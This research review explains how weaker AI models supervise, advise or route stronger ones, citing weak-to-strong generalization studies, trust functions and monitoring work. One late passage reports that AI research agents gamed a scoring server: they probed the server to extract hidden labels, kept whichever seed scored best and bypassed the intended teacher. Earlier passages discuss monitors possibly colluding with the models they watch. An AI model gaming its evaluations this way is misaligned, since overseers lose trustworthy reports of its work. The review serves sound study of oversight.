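# How a weaker AI model can steer a stronger one: supervision, routing and scaffolding

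## What it means for a weaker model to steer a stronger one

In several branches of AI research, a smaller or less capable language model directs a more capable one. The weaker model may label the stronger one's training examples, influence its choice of words, write advice into its prompt, choose which of several strong models answers a question, or write the program in which a strong model works. Businesses that rent a powerful model want this to succeed so that they can adapt the model to their needs without retraining it. Safety researchers want it to succeed because they expect AI systems to become more capable than any human overseer, and they are trying to learn whether a weaker party can still steer such systems.

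### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits the text into them before the model runs. After "the taxpayer is due a", most of the probability goes to "refund". To write a paragraph, the software runs the model, picks a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then repeats these steps hundreds of times.

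What the function computes depends on its weights, which are numbers; a large model has billions of them. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as good answers to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program rates it, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. When people supply the ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call RLHF the main way developers steer their models.

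Customers of the strongest commercial models rarely work directly with the weights. They send text to the model and get text back through an API (application programming interface). A model that allows nothing more is a black box. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while someone trains or uses another model around it. A black box is therefore always frozen for the customer, and the owner of an open model can choose to freeze it too.

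### Weak, strong and steering

The strong model is whichever of the two does better on the task at hand, whatever its absolute ability. Burns and colleagues used supervisors at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to label data for GPT-4. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to direct GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which were strong only by comparison. For their larger experiments in *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a weak model with 276 billion weights, roughly forty times as many as the *Weak-for-Strong* model. It counts as weak because the larger model in its family has 975 billion.

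Steering means any use of the weak model's output that changes what the strong model does, or which strong model acts, toward a chosen goal. A model can be worse at nearly everything and still have information that the stronger one lacks. For example, an accounting firm may have house rules about which borderline medical costs it will deduct. A large commercial model knows far more tax law than any small model the firm could train, but it has never seen those rules.

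*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this kind of gap, using reviews of films and other media written for five named users, each with a preferred length that the prompt never mentioned. A small model with 7 billion weights wrote a line of advice for each request, and a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the review. The researchers trained the small model using a score for how close the review came to the preferred length, and it eventually reached 0.94 out of 1.0. The same pairing produced no significant improvement on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, because GPT-4o mini had already learned the mathematics and the advisor had nothing to learn that would help.

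A weak model can supply reasoning as well as information. Liang and colleagues argue that a weak teacher, even if it is worse at solving problems, can write a reasoning step that leads the stronger model to a better answer. But an untrained weak model tends to make the stronger model's answers worse. When Asawa and colleagues let an untrained advisor comment on tax calculations by GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. After training, the advisor raised accuracy to 76.8%.

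### Distillation, monitoring and speculative decoding

Distillation runs the other way: the strong model teaches the weak one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name. Their small network learned from the probabilities that a large network assigned to every possible answer, the wrong ones included. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far greater one than of passing for a carrot, and such ratios carry much of what the large network has learned about the world. To bring them out, the method divides each raw score z by a "temperature" T before converting the scores to probabilities:

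qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature T flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities become large enough to learn from. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

The term "distillation" now also covers training on a stronger model's written answers or reasoning, according to LawAI, a research institute for AI law. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and accuses three rivals of distilling Claude without permission.

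Training a strong model on a weak model's answers can follow the same procedure as distillation, in which one model produces labels and the other fits them. The usual goal of distillation is for the student to copy its teacher perfectly. But a strong student that does this with a weak teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes, which Burns and colleagues treat as the outcome to avoid.

Monitoring is closer to steering, but a monitor only reports what it finds, and somebody else decides what happens next. The monitor reads what a strong model does, often including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the aim is to detect dangerous actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitors that flag behaviour so that responders can intervene.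 If a developer uses a monitor's scores as rewards in training, the monitor becomes a judge and its output steers the strong model.

Speculative decoding is the clearest example of a method that isn't steering, although it looks the most like it. A small "draft" model proposes several tokens, and the large "target" model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced an acceptance rule that cancels the draft model's influence on the output. Let q(x) and p(x) be the probabilities that the draft and target models, respectively, give to token x. If q(x) ≤ p(x), the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it rejects the token with probability 1 − p(x)/q(x) and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to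 p − q.

Suppose only two words are possible. The draft model gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 and "balance" 0.2, while the target model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes "refund" 80% of the time, and the rule keeps it with probability 0.5/0.8, so "refund" is the output 50% of the time. The rule replaces "refund" with "balance" the other 30% of the time. Together with the 20% of the time that the draft model proposes "balance", this brings "balance" to 50% as well, which matches the target model's probabilities.

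The guarantee holds for any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random. Tuning the draft model to favour refunds would change only the speed. In experiments by Leviathan and colleagues, the large model T5-XXL ran two to three times faster with the same output distribution. Some later variants drop the guarantee. *Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2025) mentions one that uses the technique to decide when a small model should defer to a large one, so the output can keep the small model's words where the large model would have written others.

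### What the steerer may change

Tax returns make a useful running example, because strong models still find them hard and an accountant can check them line by line. In mid-2025, Column Tax's *TaxCalcBench* found that the best models computed fewer than a third of its federal returns correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. On *TaxLab*, a separate and more recent test from Columbia University's DAPLab, Claude Opus 5.5 gets every checked field right in 64.0% of filings, the best result of nine models. Its remaining errors are unevenly spread, and its error rate on the medical and dental deduction is 5.2 times its average. A specialised helper might fix this sort of narrow weakness.

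Suppose the accounting firm rents a strong model and owns a small one that it has tuned on its files and house rules. The firm's options then depend on its access, meaning what it may change in or around the strong model.

Fine-tuning makes the deepest change because it alters the strong model's weights. The small model labels several thousand old cases with the medical deductions the firm would allow, and the strong model trains on those labels. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that this kind of control is tied to the model that was trained. A firm that moves to a newer model therefore has to start again. A less invasive method leaves the weights alone and changes the token probabilities as the strong model writes. When the strong model reaches the medical line, the small model makes the firm's usual treatment more likely and the alternatives less likely. This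 requires access to the probabilities at every token, which many closed services do not provide.

The remaining forms work on a black box. If the small model can change the input text, it reads the client's papers and adds a note to the prompt about which medical costs the firm counts. *ExecTune* (2026) stresses that such plain-language guidance works through a closed API, while methods that work on tokens do not. If the small model can choose between models, it sends a salaried employee's return to a cheap one and a return with foreign income to an expensive one. If it controls the surrounding program, it writes a script in which one model call extracts the figures, ordinary code does the sums and another call checks the deduction against the firm's rules.

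This order runs from the inside of the model outward, not from most to least powerful. A program can also add text and pick models, so whoever writes it may control a great deal without seeing any weights. Closed weights don't always rule out fine-tuning, since some vendors offer it as a service. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, as one of their comparisons.

### Seeing, changing and scoring

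Transparency, or what an observer can see of the strong model, is separate from access. It ranges from internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) through token probabilities and written reasoning down to final answers alone. Someone who downloads an open model may change all its weights and still be unable to tell why it claimed a deduction, while a customer of a closed model may be able to read pages of its reasoning without being able to change any weights. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written reasoning may be illegible or encoded, and some reasoning may not be written down at all. A weak overseer must also be able to use the text it reads. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), detection depends on the monitor's own capability, on its not colluding with the model it watches,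 and on its resistance to persuasive but biased reasoning.

The source of the measure of success is a separate question from access and transparency. The accounting firm might score a return against one completed by a qualified accountant, or it might ask the small model whether the return looks right. Burns and colleagues isolated this difference by fine-tuning the same strong model on a weak model's labels and, separately, on correct answers. Access was identical in both cases, and only the source of the feedback differed. On most tasks, the model trained on correct answers did clearly better.

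Nie and colleagues use a shorter classification, with three ways for a weak model to steer strong ones. It can supervise a strong model by providing training labels, send each query to one of several strong models, or design workflows, which are programs of prompts and calls that get more out of a strong model on a given task. The third is their own proposal. The classification separates methods by whether the weak model produces a label, a choice or a program. It omits methods that shift token probabilities or give written advice. It also does not cover where feedback comes from, although their workflow designer learns from questions with known answers, which a supervisor of superhuman systems would not have. *Allspark* classifies the work by whether the strong model is trainable or frozen. This shows what each method requires of the strong model, but it does not cover the source of feedback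 either.

### Customisation and oversight

The case for customisation is mostly about money and permission. Nie and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a strong model can be prohibitively expensive, and impossible when its owner keeps it closed. Training even a small advisor against a leading model is expensive. Asawa and colleagues estimate that 200 examples, with 20 passes and 8 attempts at each, would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars. They trained their advisors against cheaper models and then attached them to expensive ones. A customer needs evidence that an advisor, at an acceptable price, improves scores on fresh cases with known answers more than simpler remedies such as a better prompt. Asawa and colleagues' tax advisor meets much of that standard. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on a test set of only 25 taxpayers from the easiest level of the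 benchmark.

In oversight, by contrast, nobody has the answers. Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, and no human can reliably judge whether the code is safe or does what was asked. A test of a method meant for that case has to withhold the correct answers during training and use them only for grading afterwards. This separation is hard to maintain. The researchers acknowledge that they checked results against correct answers many times while refining their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from this process.

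They also name two ways in which such experiments may make the method look better than it is. Future models may be very good at imitating human judgement, including its errors, whereas the strong models in their tests may not have learned to imitate a small model's mistakes. Those strong models were also trained on a lot of human writing that displayed the skills being tested, so these skills may have been easier to draw out than superhuman ones would be. A customer need not worry about either point as long as the score on real cases goes up. Unlike an overseer, a customer can also usually assume that the strong model will cooperate.

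Papers sometimes mix the motives. Nie and colleagues give one reason to train a weak model to direct strong ones: people may be unable to predict or understand the behaviour of superintelligent models. Their evidence, however, is accuracy on eleven benchmarks with known answers. They suggest that training could also teach the weak model to avoid harmful workflows, but say they did not optimise for safety.

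## Training the strong model on the weak model's labels

If the accounting firm fine-tunes a strong model on its small model's labels, the strong model may learn the small model's mistakes as well as the firm's own rules. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much of its ability a strong model keeps after this kind of training, and most later work on the subject uses their experiment or a variation of it.

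### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with known correct answers in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on the first half, using the correct answers. They then recorded its predictions on the second half as weak labels. On yes-or-no questions, each weak label was a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", so it included the supervisor's uncertainty. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. To estimate the best the large model could do, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct answers. They tested all three models on new questions.

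In the firm's case, an accountant would label the first few thousand returns, the small model would learn from those and label the rest, and the strong model would train only on the small model's labels.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct answers 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also get 60% and have a PGR of 0, while one that got 90% would have a PGR of 1.

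The formula leaves out the strong model's score before training. If the model could already answer 80% of the questions with a good prompt, then training on the weak labels has lowered its score to 75%, and the PGR is still 0.5. This problem affects some of the experiments below, and a customer in particular should want to know the untrained score.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

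The 2023 experiments used only models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and larger students tended to recover more.

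Results were worse in chess, where the models had to give the best next move after reading the moves leading up to a position. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but for any given supervisor it fell with larger students. Some students of very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, because the pretraining data included many chess games.

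The worst results came from reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two replies a person will prefer so that it can score a chatbot's answers during RLHF. Students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy was to reward the student for trusting its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, written CE, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that uses the student's own answer as a label:

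L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's rounded answer, f̂(x), is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight on that answer. Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded up to 1, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training instead moves the student slightly up from 0.8. If the supervisor's probability is close to 0 or 1 and the student's is near 0.5, the student's answer may still round to the supervisor's side, and training then moves the student towards the supervisor's answer.

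Burns and colleagues started α at zero, so that the student first trained on the weak labels alone, and raised it over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They chose the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was true because they had balanced the datasets. It also makes this version practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

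The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. Putting weakly labelled examples into the prompt, which needs no access to the weights, matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest students, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

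The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It tested 25 datasets, dropped four on which every model was near perfect, and found a positive PGR on the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. The benefit of the confidence loss was harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence for a typical benefit. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect with models of about this size, so this doesn't contradict their result.

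Most of EleutherAI's other modifications failed. The team used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They did this twice, with no consistent gain. Penalising uncertain predictions didn't convincingly help, and neither did training only on questions where the student's predictions were uncertain. The group suggests that plain fine-tuning may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. It also notes that results varied so much between datasets that anyone supervising a superhuman model would need a more reliable source of truth to check whether the training had worked.

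### Smaller steps

Since students did best on chess puzzles when their supervisors were close to their own size, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for an even larger one, until the chain reaches the strong model. Their chains passed through two intermediate sizes and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it had levelled off under plain fine-tuning.

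Early tests showed only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. This makes sense, because a wider gap between the models had not lowered the PGR in either setting.

Preparatory training worked better for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point of highest test accuracy, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%. The researchers call this way of stopping cheating because it requires the correct answers.

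### Deciding which labels to keep

Another approach is to remove labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not once 70% to 80% were. EleutherAI instead trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the weak labels from the strong model's activations, and dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most with the label. Strong models trained on the remaining data did worse than with plain fine-tuning.

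Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much better results by using the weak model's hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer computes for the final token of an answer. A small neural network takes this list as input and outputs a trust score, the probability that the answer is correct. They train the network on questions with known answers, such as those in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, then apply it to the weak model's answers on other question sets without using the correct answers to those questions. The strong model learns only from the answers with the highest trust scores.

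The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their pairs of models. The three training columns use equal numbers of examples.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on random weak labels | Trained on trusted weak labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
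| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, while PGR is measured from the teacher's, so their recovery figures can't be compared directly with other researchers' PGR figures. In the first row, random weak labels raised OLMo2-13B's score from 73.8% to 74.7%, which is 12% of the possible improvement, while trusted labels recovered 96%. The PGR of the student trained on random weak labels would be 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 without any training.

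In the last row, the student trained on weak labels beat the students trained on correct ones. The students with correct labels learned from ordinary puzzles, while the trust function had selected particular puzzles, generally easier ones. A student trained on the selected puzzles with the dataset's correct moves instead of the teacher's still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it, because training on random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. A small part of the advantage came from the labels themselves, because some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were better than the recorded answer, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

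Trust functions also make bootstrapping more effective. In a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, the largest model reached 48.2% on chess when the labels were filtered at every step. Without filtering, it reached 39.1%, barely more than when it was trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

How many labels to keep is a separate decision, and the paper offers a rule for people who have a small set of checked examples from the target task. For each possible cut-off θ on the trust score, it computes an upper bound on the share of bad labels:

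U(θ) = r(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here r(θ) is the share of wrong labels among the n checked examples that pass the cut-off, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Suppose 400 checked examples pass, 2% are wrong, and δ is 0.05. The bound is then about 8%, which meets a target of 10%. If only 100 pass, the same 2% gives a bound of about 14%, so the rule rejects the cut-off. In the researchers' test with a 10% target, the rule kept 16.1% of the data, and the true error rate stayed under the target.

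The method suits the accounting firm well because the firm owns the small model, can read its hidden states, and has old returns that accountants have already checked. It suits oversight less well because the trust function needs some questions with known answers. The function carried over from one multiple-choice test to another, but it worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different format, such as from multiple choice to chess. If the weak supervisor is a person, there are also no hidden states to read.

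### Training on the weak model's reasoning

So far the weak model has supplied only answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned larger models on the full chains of thought that small models wrote for competition mathematics problems. The small models had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the larger models had not.

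Yuan and colleagues trained a student with 7 billion weights on traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion. On the MATH test set, the teacher scored 59.0%, and training raised the student's score from 60.2% to 79.0%. A copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning scored 80.2%, so the student recovered 94% of the gains that reinforcement learning would have brought. This measure works like the PGR, with the copy trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling. But for this result they used only the traces that ended in the correct answer, and selecting those required an answer key. With all the traces, the student reached 71.2%, or 58% of the gap.

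*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* also describes a student that learned only from traces with wrong final answers and still reached 70.2%, almost as much as with the full mixture. In one example, the teacher set up a solution properly but got the arithmetic wrong, and the student kept the structure and corrected the numbers. The teacher's habit of working through a problem at length seems to matter more than its size. A student trained on unfiltered traces from the 1.5-billion-weight teacher scored 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for one trained on traces from a 32-billion-weight model that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

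A teacher can be too weak to improve the student. An even smaller teacher, with half a billion weights, scored 32.2%, and training on its unfiltered traces lowered the 7-billion-weight student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The recovery measure was still 41%, because it counts gains from the teacher's score rather than the student's original score, so it can be positive even when training makes the student worse.

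The method is an attractive way to save money, because training the student on filtered traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher took about 1/25 as long as reinforcement learning. But the results are weaker evidence about oversight than they seem, since the teachers had learned to reason from rewards that depended on correct answers.

### Choosing a supervisor

A firm with several small models also has to decide which should teach the strong one. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate model can be a bad choice, because a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors.

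One small model might refuse travel costs to every client over 65, while another occasionally misreads digits. A strong model trained on either one's labels can easily learn the rule about older clients because it is simple, but will tend to average out the misread digits, which are harder to learn. The second model may therefore be the better teacher even if it makes more mistakes.

The theory makes this exact for students that can express only a limited range of functions, such as a linear model on fixed features. Split a supervisor's error e into a part that the student can express, e₁, and a part that it can't, e₂. In the simplest case the average squared errors are:

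supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. If A is zero, a supervisor with errors of 1 and 4 in the two parts can produce a better student than one with errors of 3 and 0. The first supervisor has a larger total error, 5 compared with 3, but its student ends up with an error of 1, while the second supervisor's student ends up with an error of 3.

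Li and Cai show that comparing the supervisors' answers with each other can't, in general, reveal the inherited part, however much unlabelled data there is, because an error that all the supervisors share can't be distinguished from the truth. They construct two situations in which every supervisor and every student gives the same answers in both, but the best way to weight the supervisors is opposite. A few correct labels are enough to tell which weighting is better. The expected loss from choosing the wrong weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of supervisors and n is the number of correct labels. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation, so a firm comparing three small models might need only a modest number of checked returns.

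The practical importance of this is still unknown because the proofs assume a linear student and squared error, and the experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had a pattern and 0.70 when they had none, but the difference could be larger or smaller for language models.

### An automated search for better methods

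In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do most of the research into improving on plain weak labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

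They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and could send predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and no other guidance. After five days, or about 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000. Without the separate starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score.

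One of the winning methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on a simple fact about comparisons. If a model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B, it should give B a 30% chance when the two replies appear in the opposite order. The method works in five steps:

1. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and searches its hidden states for a direction that gives consistent answers. This needs no labels, but it leaves open which end of the direction means "better". The method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
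2. It compares the resulting verdicts with the weak labels. Examples on which the two agree get a large weight, and examples on which they disagree get a very small one.
3. It fine-tunes the strong model on a sample of the data drawn according to these weights.
4. It makes small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and moves towards the changes that make the model's answers both more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
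5. It repeats all of this 16 times with different random starting points and averages the predictions, ignoring the extremes.

The weak teacher's labels only set the direction and guide one pass of training. After that, the method relies on the strong model's own consistency.

Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, allows for errors in the teacher's labels. It first uses several prompts, with the replies in both orders, to get the untrained strong model's estimate of which reply is better. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each type of example and combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule. For example, the strong model might give reply A a 70% chance of being better while the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the method chooses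 A instead. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 21%, and the method keeps the teacher's choice. The method trains the student on these revised labels, uses its predictions to better estimate the teacher's reliability, and runs the process once more.

All of these scores depended on a server that knew the correct answers. Oversight needs methods that work on tasks where no such server exists, so the transfer tests matter more than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

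The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method, which had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, which produced preferences too weak to correct many labels.

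The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Most directly, agents extracted the labels of the examples they were least sure about by sending the server two sets of predictions that differed in a single answer and seeing which scored higher. The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even an agent that used none of these exploits could submit as often as it liked and keep whatever scored best, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

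In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against this more carefully. They hid one benchmark per problem from the agents and had another model inspect every method's code before scoring it. The agents' leading methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, which included deception and sycophancy, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents were working towards publicly available safety benchmarks, and no weak model supplied the labels. The experiment is good evidence that automated research can produce methods that transfer, but it did not test whether such research can produce better weak-to-strong methods.

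## Why a student can surpass its weak supervisor, and when it cannot

A student can only beat its supervisor by failing to fit some of the labels, and it has to fail on the right ones. The usual argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The strong model already represents the right answer, or something close to it, so the labels only have to point it out.
2. The supervisor's mistakes are harder for the strong model to fit than the truth.
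3. Training stops, or something constrains it, before the strong model learns the mistakes too.

None of these is true of every model and task.

### What pre-training supplies

If a student gets the right answers from its pre-training, it should fail to surpass its supervisor early in pre-training and succeed later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two models saved during pre-training, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each copy and trained only a final linear layer on labels from a supervisor with about a billion weights. The task was to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful or less harmful. The first 15 or so copies of Pythia failed to beat the supervisor. Later copies beat it, and the results then levelled off and fluctuated.

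The researchers also measured how well a linear probe could detect concepts in each copy's activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results and predicted success better than the usual pre-training loss. Some of this correlation is expected, because the student was itself a linear layer on the same activations.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) is more specific about what pre-training might supply. In its mathematical model, each task corresponds to a direction in a space of d dimensions. Pre-training has narrowed the search to a subspace of s dimensions but has not found the direction itself. The paper proves that the student can then learn the direction from weak labels, using a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2), regardless of d. If s is 100, this is on the order of 1,000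 examples, even if d is 10,000. The student also keeps its other skills. But the proof assumes the pre-trained subspace and guarantees only that the student's error falls to roughly the weak model's, so it explains how weak labels can draw out a skill better than how the student surpasses its supervisor.

The 2023 OpenAI experiments offer more direct evidence from language models. Linear probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. Fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels before training the same kind of probe raised accuracy to 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. The weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though many of the labels were wrong.

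However, the strong models had probably already seen these skills in human writing, a problem the OpenAI researchers call pre-training leakage. For example, one of the datasets contains simple science questions, and GPT-4's pre-training data very probably included similar questions with answers. By contrast, a model might acquire a superhuman skill only through reinforcement learning or as a by-product of other training.

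The researchers ran one test without this kind of leakage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a student built on DINO, a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student did much better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers in pre-training. But the objects were visible in the photographs and people can easily name them, so the experiment didn't test a skill that people lack.

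### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Training rewards a student for matching its supervisor's labels, even when a label is wrong and the student represents the right answer. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why the student may still answer correctly, using the example of a very crude supervisor. This supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label.

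Suppose a review reads, "The only incredible thing is that I stayed to the end." The rule wrongly labels it positive, but would correctly label a paraphrase that used the word "horrible". Suppose also that the training data contains this review and four such paraphrases, and that the student gives the same answer to texts that mean the same thing. Calling all five positive would contradict four labels, while calling them all negative would contradict only one, so training on the weak labels pushes the student towards the correct answer. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction, a pseudolabel being a label that comes from a model or rule.

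In a related effect called coverage expansion, the student labels reviews that the rule leaves unlabeled. For example, it calls "I want my money back" negative because that review is similar to others that contain "horrible".

Both effects depend on how the student represents text. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It then copies all the rule's mistakes and is useless on reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

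Their theorem measures how closely the mistakes are mixed in with correct labels. Take any large enough share of the correctly labelled reviews that a student might get right. Its paraphrases must reach at least c times that share of the mislabelled reviews. With c at 0.85, for example, half of the correctly labelled reviews would have paraphrases among at least 42% of the mislabelled ones. If α is the supervisor's error rate, and the student always treats paraphrases alike, then:

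student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

The table compares this bound with the results on real film reviews that the rule had labelled. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

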